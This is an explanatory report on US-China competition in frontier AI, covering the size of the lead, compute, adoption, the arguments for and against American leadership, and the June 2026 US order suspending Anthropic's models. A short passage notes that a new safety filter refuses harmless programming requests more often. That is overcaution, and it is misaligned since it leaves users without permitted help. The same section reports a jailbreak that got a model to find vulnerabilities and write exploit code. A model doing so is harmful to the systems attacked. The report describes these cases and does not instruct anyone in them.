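# American and Chinese leadership in frontier AI: the arguments for each, and whether the competition should be limited

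## What it means to lead in frontier AI, and where the United States and China stand

Almost all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are American or Chinese. American companies have better models and far more hardware. Chinese companies are some months behind, and publish much of what they build for anyone to use. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the American lead is good for other countries, whether Chinese leadership would be worse, and whether the two countries should compete at full speed. They also use "lead" in several senses, and the figures they quote often measure different things.

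### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. These models can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without help. Their abilities depend on their weights, or parameters, which are numbers the developer adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

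Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that companies use to train models and run them for customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of AI development. American companies design the best chips, so the US government can try to hold China back with export controls, which are rules that ban foreign sales of chips, chipmaking equipment or access to AI models, or require a license for them.

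The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. China's best-known models are mostly open and America's are mostly closed, a contrast drawn in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service, and OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all published open models.

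Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The developer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it is visible), and trains the weaker model to imitate them. The method is effective. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

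Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, although since September 2026 US officials have also used the word for advanced AI in general. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them.

### Turning points

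- 2017: the Chinese government publishes a plan to make China the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030.
- October 2022: the Biden administration restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and adds further controls in 2023.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases a model that rivals the best American ones, and the chip designer Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value in a day.
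- July 2025: the Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- April 2026: Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, and some American analysts conclude that China has caught up.
- 2026: Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping hold summits, and in September their governments agree to talks on AI.

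### The best models

A country can lead in AI by having the best models, the most compute, the widest use of AI at home or the widest use of its AI abroad. "The lead" usually refers to models, and evaluators usually measure that lead in months. They run many tests, combine the results into one score, and work out how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

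Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps such an index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. Press accounts of the longer trend can be less precise. DW wrote in July 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind, but no gap in Epoch's record since 2023 comes near five years.

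Estimates for 2026 are mostly close to the old average. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In early December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated it at six to seven. These estimates are within two months of each other, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments and both December pieces aim to show that the United States has room to slow down.

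Other assessments put China much closer to the United States. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI", as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

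Much of this conflict comes from how people measure the gap. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, a difference of 3%. But DeepSeek ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Near the top of a test, a few points can represent months of work, so a 3% gap and a half-year gap can both be correct. The gap also widens with each strong American release and narrows with each strong Chinese one, so measuring in the week of a launch gives an extreme value. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports those scores, warns that the gap could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile changed its tests in a way that disadvantaged the Chinese models, which may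 explain part of the difference.

General scores can also hide large differences between subjects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks, although it came close to them on general indices that same month. The test was preliminary and covered only one subject, but it is the one that worries security officials most.

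Reports sometimes confuse how far open models trail closed ones with how far China trails the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, on average since January. That was eight points on its index, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model is sometimes Chinese, as CAISI (2026) thought GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, probably was at its release. In that case, China's lag on the same tests is no longer than the open lag, and it is shorter if another Chinese company has a better closed model. When the best open model is American, the open lag doesn't show how far behind China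 is. It also matters which skills the tests cover. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cyber skills, but Tom's Hardware seems to have repeated its figure as a general one.

The best estimate of the gap for the end of 2026 is six to seven months, though anything from three to nine is defensible. This estimate covers only models that the public can use. The true gap could be larger or smaller, depending on what the companies have not yet released.

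The figure also depends on what the Americans do. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones by distilling their models, copying proven methods or reading published research. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in the Hindustan Times, thinks that stopping distillation alone could almost double the gap. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cautions that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations which American researchers recognise. These claims are plausible, so a six-month lag does not mean that China is six months from overtaking the United States.

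### Compute and money

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The gap in investment is also large. According to Stanford figures reported in Caixin Global, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, and the United States had 50 notable models to China's 30. Company budgets allow a more direct comparison. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year.

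Private investment figures leave out Chinese state funding, such as a $138 billion national venture fund that has robotics among its main targets. But the fund is smaller than what the four American companies spend in a single year, and it also covers industries other than AI. Sales don't close the gap either, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

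Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that talent, electricity and data, which are often cited as signs that China will soon overtake the United States, matter little at the frontier for now. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and a company that lacks advanced chips cannot turn spare power into compute. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chan takes electricity more seriously, because American data centres are running short of it while China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. The two views are compatible, since chips limit China today and power may limit the United States later.

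### Use at home and abroad

Leadership in domestic adoption is the hardest kind to measure. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users and OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, but ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about AGI than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, which is the purpose of the national AI Plus programme. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the software that controls robots. Qian warns that commentators often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements. China is probably ahead in building AI into physical products at scale, but the evidence is too limited to name a leader in other kinds of domestic adoption.

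Which country leads abroad depends on whether one measures use or revenue. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The two OpenRouter figures cover different periods, and its customers are developers who shop around, so neither figure describes the world market. Together, the figures suggest that Chinese models lead among users who want cheap models they can adapt, and American models among those who pay for the best.

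China's advantage here may not last. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether foreigners should still be able to download their models, according to a Financial Times report that Chatham House cites.

### Limiting the rival and limiting the race

Which lead matters depends on what one expects it to bring. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) distinguishes three expectations in American debate. Some people expect a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, and they care almost entirely about having the best models and the most compute. Others expect AI systems to carry their makers' values wherever people use them, so they give more weight to use abroad. A third group hopes for shared rules between the powers, as with nuclear weapons. Drexel thinks Washington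 pays too much attention to outright dominance.

"Limiting the competition" can mean two different things, and a person can want either, both or neither. It can mean limiting the rival, by slowing the other country's AI while continuing one's own, as export controls do. It can also mean limiting the race, by slowing or bounding AI development on both sides through restraint or agreement.

In May 2026 Anthropic argued for limiting the rival, asking Washington for tighter chip controls and action against distillation so that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limiting both the rival and the race in an essay that Qian quotes. He argued that American companies should pace their progress and that democracies should keep their lead "as large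 as possible" to leave room for that. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also want American companies to slow down even without a deal with Beijing, and say distillation is the channel that deserves most attention in the meantime. Someone who thinks chip controls are a provocation that makes agreement harder could want to limit only the race. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, seems to want neither limit. He warns that China is "nanoseconds behind" and asks for permission to sell it more of his company's chips.

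Combining the two limits raises the practical question of how large a lead the leader would need before it could slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who favoured widening the lead first, and none had a clear answer.

Four positions underlie these choices. Supporters of American leadership hold that democracies must stay ahead, because whoever leads will shape the rules for AI and an authoritarian state would use the best systems for repression and military power. Opponents of American leadership doubt that the US government and a handful of American companies can be trusted with so much power over everyone else. A third group holds that Chinese leadership would be better for much of the world, or at least no worse, because Chinese companies offer cheap models that other countries can run and adapt themselves. Those who would limit the competition think the speed of the race is the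 greatest danger, since it could end in loss of control or war whichever country is ahead.

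## The case for American leadership

Supporters of American leadership make five claims. AI will soon shift military and political power between states. Whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for them. An authoritarian government could use those systems to repress people without needing human enforcers. Voters and courts can correct an elected government. And a comfortable lead gives the country ahead time to make AI safe.

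The argument for American leadership includes a moral claim, that governments people can correct are preferable, and an empirical one, that China already uses AI for surveillance. Most of its other claims are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, so anyone who expects slower progress in AI has less reason to accept the argument.

Much of the current argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Dario Amodei developed another version in two long essays, and the Trump administration has its own. Both essayists had money at stake. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

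### Military power

In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had little or no advantage in numbers. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and early stealth.

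He argues that with superintelligence, billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI could then give as great a military advantage as the coalition's lead of decades. He thinks it would even defeat nuclear deterrence, because the leader could find the rival's submarines, sabotage its forces with tiny drones and build vast numbers of missile interceptors.

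The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades can decide a war, but it is no evidence that AI could produce such a lead in a year or two. New weapons need testing, materials and factories as well as ideas, and Aschenbrenner's argument relies on robots building more factories quickly. He admits that unknown obstacles could slow this down.

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion but hedges more. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He thinks such AI could be one or two years away, or much further. He doesn't see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled it and no one else had anything similar. He isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would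 fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

Anthropic's more immediate evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. The advantage of being first is plausible because this ability already exists and a state can put new software to use within weeks, though a head start in finding software flaws is far from military dominance.

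### Rules and repression

Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the norms for its use, including whose security and interests it serves. The White House gives a slightly different reason for wanting to win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by predicting that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, as Asia Times reports. If influence comes from wide use, a country with the best model could still lose to a rival whose cheaper models have more users. Chinese open models already have more downloads than American ones.

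The claim about repression starts from a weakness of dictatorships. They need police, soldiers and censors, and some of those people will refuse the worst orders. Amodei describes four kinds of AI that could replace them or make them far more effective:

- swarms of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around
- surveillance that reads all electronic communication and lists everyone who disagrees with the government
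- personal AI agents that get to know people over years and gradually change their opinions
- strategic advice on how to gain and keep power, from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck"

Aschenbrenner adds that such a regime might never end. Every past dictatorship was vulnerable to coups and uprisings, he argues, but a robotic army and police force would obey one leader perfectly. He is therefore prepared to accept large risks to prevent an authoritarian victory.

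Amodei ranks the CCP first among the threats because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Anthropic cites the facial recognition and biometric data collection that Chinese security agencies use in Xinjiang, and the surveillance technology that China sells to other autocrats.

An American lead would not by itself remove the danger of repression inside China. The AI a government needs to watch and silence its own citizens may be well short of the best in the world. Amodei concedes that even if no power could overwhelm the others, each could still repress its own population. So the fear of repression is a better argument for keeping advanced chips out of China than for having the best models. Amodei calls blocking the sale of chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single action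 available.

### Why elected governments, and why a large lead

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a political system that allows experiments, tolerates disagreement and can correct its errors. He says he isn't relying on American values being better. This is more persuasive than simply claiming that America is virtuous, because it allows for serious American mistakes. But it requires American institutions to keep correcting those mistakes, and whether they will is an empirical question. The argument also gives less comfort to people in third countries, who can't vote in American elections.

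The safety argument depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months during that period to check that it still controlled its systems, while a country with a two-month lead would feel forced to carry on. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Amodei makes the same case for chip controls, which he says would give democracies a "buffer" of a few years to build AI more carefully.

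But a lead over China doesn't slow the competition between American companies. Amodei recognises this, and wants a common legal framework and industry standards to manage that competition. His version of the argument therefore depends on American regulation as well as an American lead. He has since gone further and called for companies to slow down.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 turns these ideas into a policy programme. It divides the competition into four fronts:

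- intelligence: which countries build the most capable models
- domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in their own economies and public services
- global distribution: whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on
- resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, partly because the best models also attract the most customers. But it warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. It says little about resilience.

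In Anthropic's good scenario, Washington tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company makes another advance as large as Mythos Preview, China doesn't have something similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules and repair their computer networks. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts more allies, who strengthen it by widening the market for American AI.

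In the bad scenario, Washington fails to act or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Beijing puts them to work faster across the economy and the army. Chinese military hackers get into critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer markets, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on them. The data centres use older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips meet much of its domestic demand.

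America's current lead is roughly a few months. Anthropic warns in its announcement of the paper that China could overtake America, but in the paper's bad scenario China is still slightly behind. In that scenario, 2028 is worse than the present because both countries have much more powerful AI. The scenario therefore depends more on Anthropic's forecast of how fast AI will improve than on China catching up.

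The choice of two scenarios also favours Anthropic's conclusion. Neither scenario covers the possibility that China catches up despite tighter US controls, or that the United States gains a large lead and misuses it. The scenarios describe what Anthropic hopes and fears, but they aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is.

Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. All three would help its business by slowing its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from copying and opening foreign markets. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with the data company Palantir. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's reasoning to religious dogma, with fixed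 beliefs and no willingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the claims for which the company shows no calculation, such as the lead of 12 to 24 months.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months, which assumes that China can't follow American companies at all, is near the bottom of that range. But Anthropic's measures would leave most published research open to Chinese companies. Tighter chip controls could make up some of the difference. A lead of about a year therefore seems possible if enforcement works well, but two years looks optimistic.

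How long such a lead would last is also unclear. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. Yet Amodei admits in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* that chip controls can hold China back for a few years at most, since it will eventually make its own chips. He would refuse to sell chips even if powerful AI were much further away. But the lead can provide time for safety only if the dangerous period comes within those few years, and nobody can check that forecast in advance.

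### Talks from a position of strength

Some supporters of an American lead also favour agreements with China. Anthropic supports talks on safety and thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage, because it would then have more to offer and more to threaten with. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks the offer would also make China less tempted to sabotage American AI in desperation.

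Aschenbrenner takes as his model the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. That system mainly restrained countries that had no bombs. The Soviet Union, the main rival, agreed to large cuts in the 1980s, when both sides had thousands of weapons, as Aschenbrenner notes. This history therefore gives some support for bargaining with weaker states from a position of strength, but less reason to think that a great power would sign an agreement because it was losing.

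### Three versions of the argument

The Trump administration makes the most nationalist case for American leadership. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan compares the competition to the space race and lists over 90 federal actions under three headings, which *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Harvard Kennedy School describes the plan as a blueprint for acceleration. The administration also speaks of allies, but it treats American dominance as a goal in itself and sees most regulation as an obstacle to it.

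In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that AI will probably improve health and reduce poverty by its nature, but he found no strong reason to think it will favour democracy. Better propaganda and surveillance may even favour autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to win other countries over, pressing them with military superiority and offering a share in the benefits of AI to every country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries did better by joining than by competing.

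Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. They could then use AI to get uncensored information to people in autocracies and give dissidents an adviser their governments could not block. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and harms American security, regardless of its ethics.

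Amodei's argument could apply about as well to a lead by another democracy, such as Japan or France, but Trump's requires the leader to be the United States. They also disagree about regulation. Amodei's case for a lead assumes that somebody will use the extra time for safety, but he complains that the US government supports "extreme anti-regulatory policies".

Aschenbrenner's view of allies is close to Amodei's, but he expects the state to take a role more like the one it has in wartime. In *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading American companies will more or less merge under government direction, with trillions of dollars from Congress and the support of a coalition of democracies. He thinks the survival of the free world is at stake and is too important to leave to the heads of start-ups. He also doubted that chip controls would be enough,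 because he expected China to make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal whatever else it needed. Anthropic now argues almost the opposite, that a shortage of chips will hold China back if Washington enforces its chip controls, but both conclude that the United States must act at once.

### Whether a democracy would survive its own lead

AI is so dangerous in a dictatorship because the dictator would no longer need human enforcers, but neither would an elected president who wants to stay in power. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to take part, and he expects automation to remove that protection. Even some advocates of an American race to superintelligence accept the problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) admits that superintelligence would concentrate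 power in unprecedented ways, and that traditional checks and balances were not designed for it. Amodei ranks democracies with powerful AI second on his list of threats, behind the CCP and ahead of AI companies such as his own.

Aschenbrenner would put the government in charge and trust the constitution. He wrote that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). But throughout that time presidents needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, so the record is little evidence of how well those checks would hold if a government could do without them. *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes a more specific safeguard, which is to build controls like those on nuclear weapons so that no person or small group could use superintelligence alone.

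Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. Existing law may not be enough. A government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the US constitution, and AI could now analyse them all. He would therefore support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. Because he fears having too few "fingers on the button", he would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice only under strict oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

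These limits address the danger directly, but governments would have to impose them on themselves. Amodei says American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals, and that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. His company supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. Current Affairs calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given who now commands the American military.

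Supporters' best reply is that China is already undemocratic, whereas the United States only might become so. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead while American courts and elections still restrain the government, and a reason to insist on the limits before that lead becomes overwhelming. Anthropic's May 2026 paper omits those limits, and in its good scenario democratic governments use their advantage to protect civil liberties.

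## The case against American leadership

Opponents of American leadership argue that it makes other countries less secure because American AI companies have to serve a state that uses technology for war and coercion. American forces could use AI in military operations. The US government could cut off foreigners who depend on American models. Rivals could arm themselves for fear of American superiority, which would endanger their neighbours too.

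Of the three dangers, cut-offs have the best evidence, because the US government ordered one in June 2026. The other two rest more on forecasts, as does much of the case for American leadership.

The people who make these arguments want different things. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that keep other countries from developing AI. China has an interest in this position because it is the main target of American export controls. European advocates of technological sovereignty want to use critical technology without depending on another state's goodwill, but most also want to stay American allies. Some people in India want their country to build its own AI or turn to open models. American critics, such as the magazine Current Affairs, worry about who commands their country's military.

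### Military power in American hands

Much of the military argument against American leadership draws on forecasts by its supporters. A government outside Amodei's "entente" could believe his and Aschenbrenner's forecasts of overwhelming military superiority and conclude that it is in danger.

Anthropic fears what the CCP would do with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, but American agencies could use one for cyberattacks against other countries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises US government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The stated purpose is testing, but foreign governments can't check what else the agencies learn.

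American companies can refuse some military work, but the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

Allies can reply that American military strength protects them, so they benefit when it grows. Some of the defensive benefits also reach everyone. When Mythos Preview helped the makers of Firefox fix security bugs, users in every country got a safer browser. So the military argument should worry countries that have reason to fear American force much more than it worries America's allies.

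### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, especially about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to NDTV Profit (2026), about 200 organisations had access through the programme.

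Three days later the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could let a foreigner use the models only with US permission, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that earlier controls had covered chips and the tools to make them, and that this order was by several accounts the first to target specific AI models.

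The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Dean Ball, a former White House official who had contributed to the AI Action Plan, warned that users should expect to have to prove their citizenship.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It later traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

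Officials may have had other motives. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* relays a report by the news site Semafor that the White House also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never mentioned this when they discussed the controls. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Afek Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, finds it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were convenient. He also points to the government's recent clash with Anthropic. If he is right, foreign users lost access because of a badly designed safety measure or a domestic quarrel.

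### Anthropic's objections and the return of the models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company said this order met neither condition. It said the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. Other public models, it said, could find them without a jailbreak. It thought applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

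Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit. If these results are correct, the order kept little from foreign attackers, who could have got the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the question.

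On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with Washington. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

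The government kept some of its influence after it lifted the order. Ghaffary and Eastland describe a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted the company's promise to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models. OpenAI, which had received no such order, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration approved.

Washington's policy also changed direction several times within weeks. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump first delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The White House then issued a slimmer order, dated 2 June, that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s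 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance. This volatility may be worse for foreign users than a strict rule, which they could plan around.

### How allied governments reacted

The European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

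Britain had more reason to expect special treatment, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent days asking the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* gives Washington's answer as "zero chance", but the phrase comes from one unnamed source in the Telegraph. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials thought any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, which is roughly what happened. The New Statesman (2026) still concluded that even America's closest friends could expect no exception, and noted that a British-American technology deal remained on hold.

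The European Union had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) leaves it unclear how much access the Union had lost, because it describes ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, both as still negotiating access to Mythos and as one of the users that Anthropic cut off.

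The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France a few days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six were "quite annoyed and upset", and that the United States was starting an era of using its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. Newsday (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models. He told Washington that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment.

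According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. It would help the chosen partners, but Washington would still choose them. The rules may also be hard to learn. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that companies were struggling in September to understand a programme, also called "trusted partners", that offers them early access to new models.

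### Whether the order also protected other countries

Criminals can use a powerful model against targets anywhere, so keeping it from them protects people in every country. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, went further and argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak.

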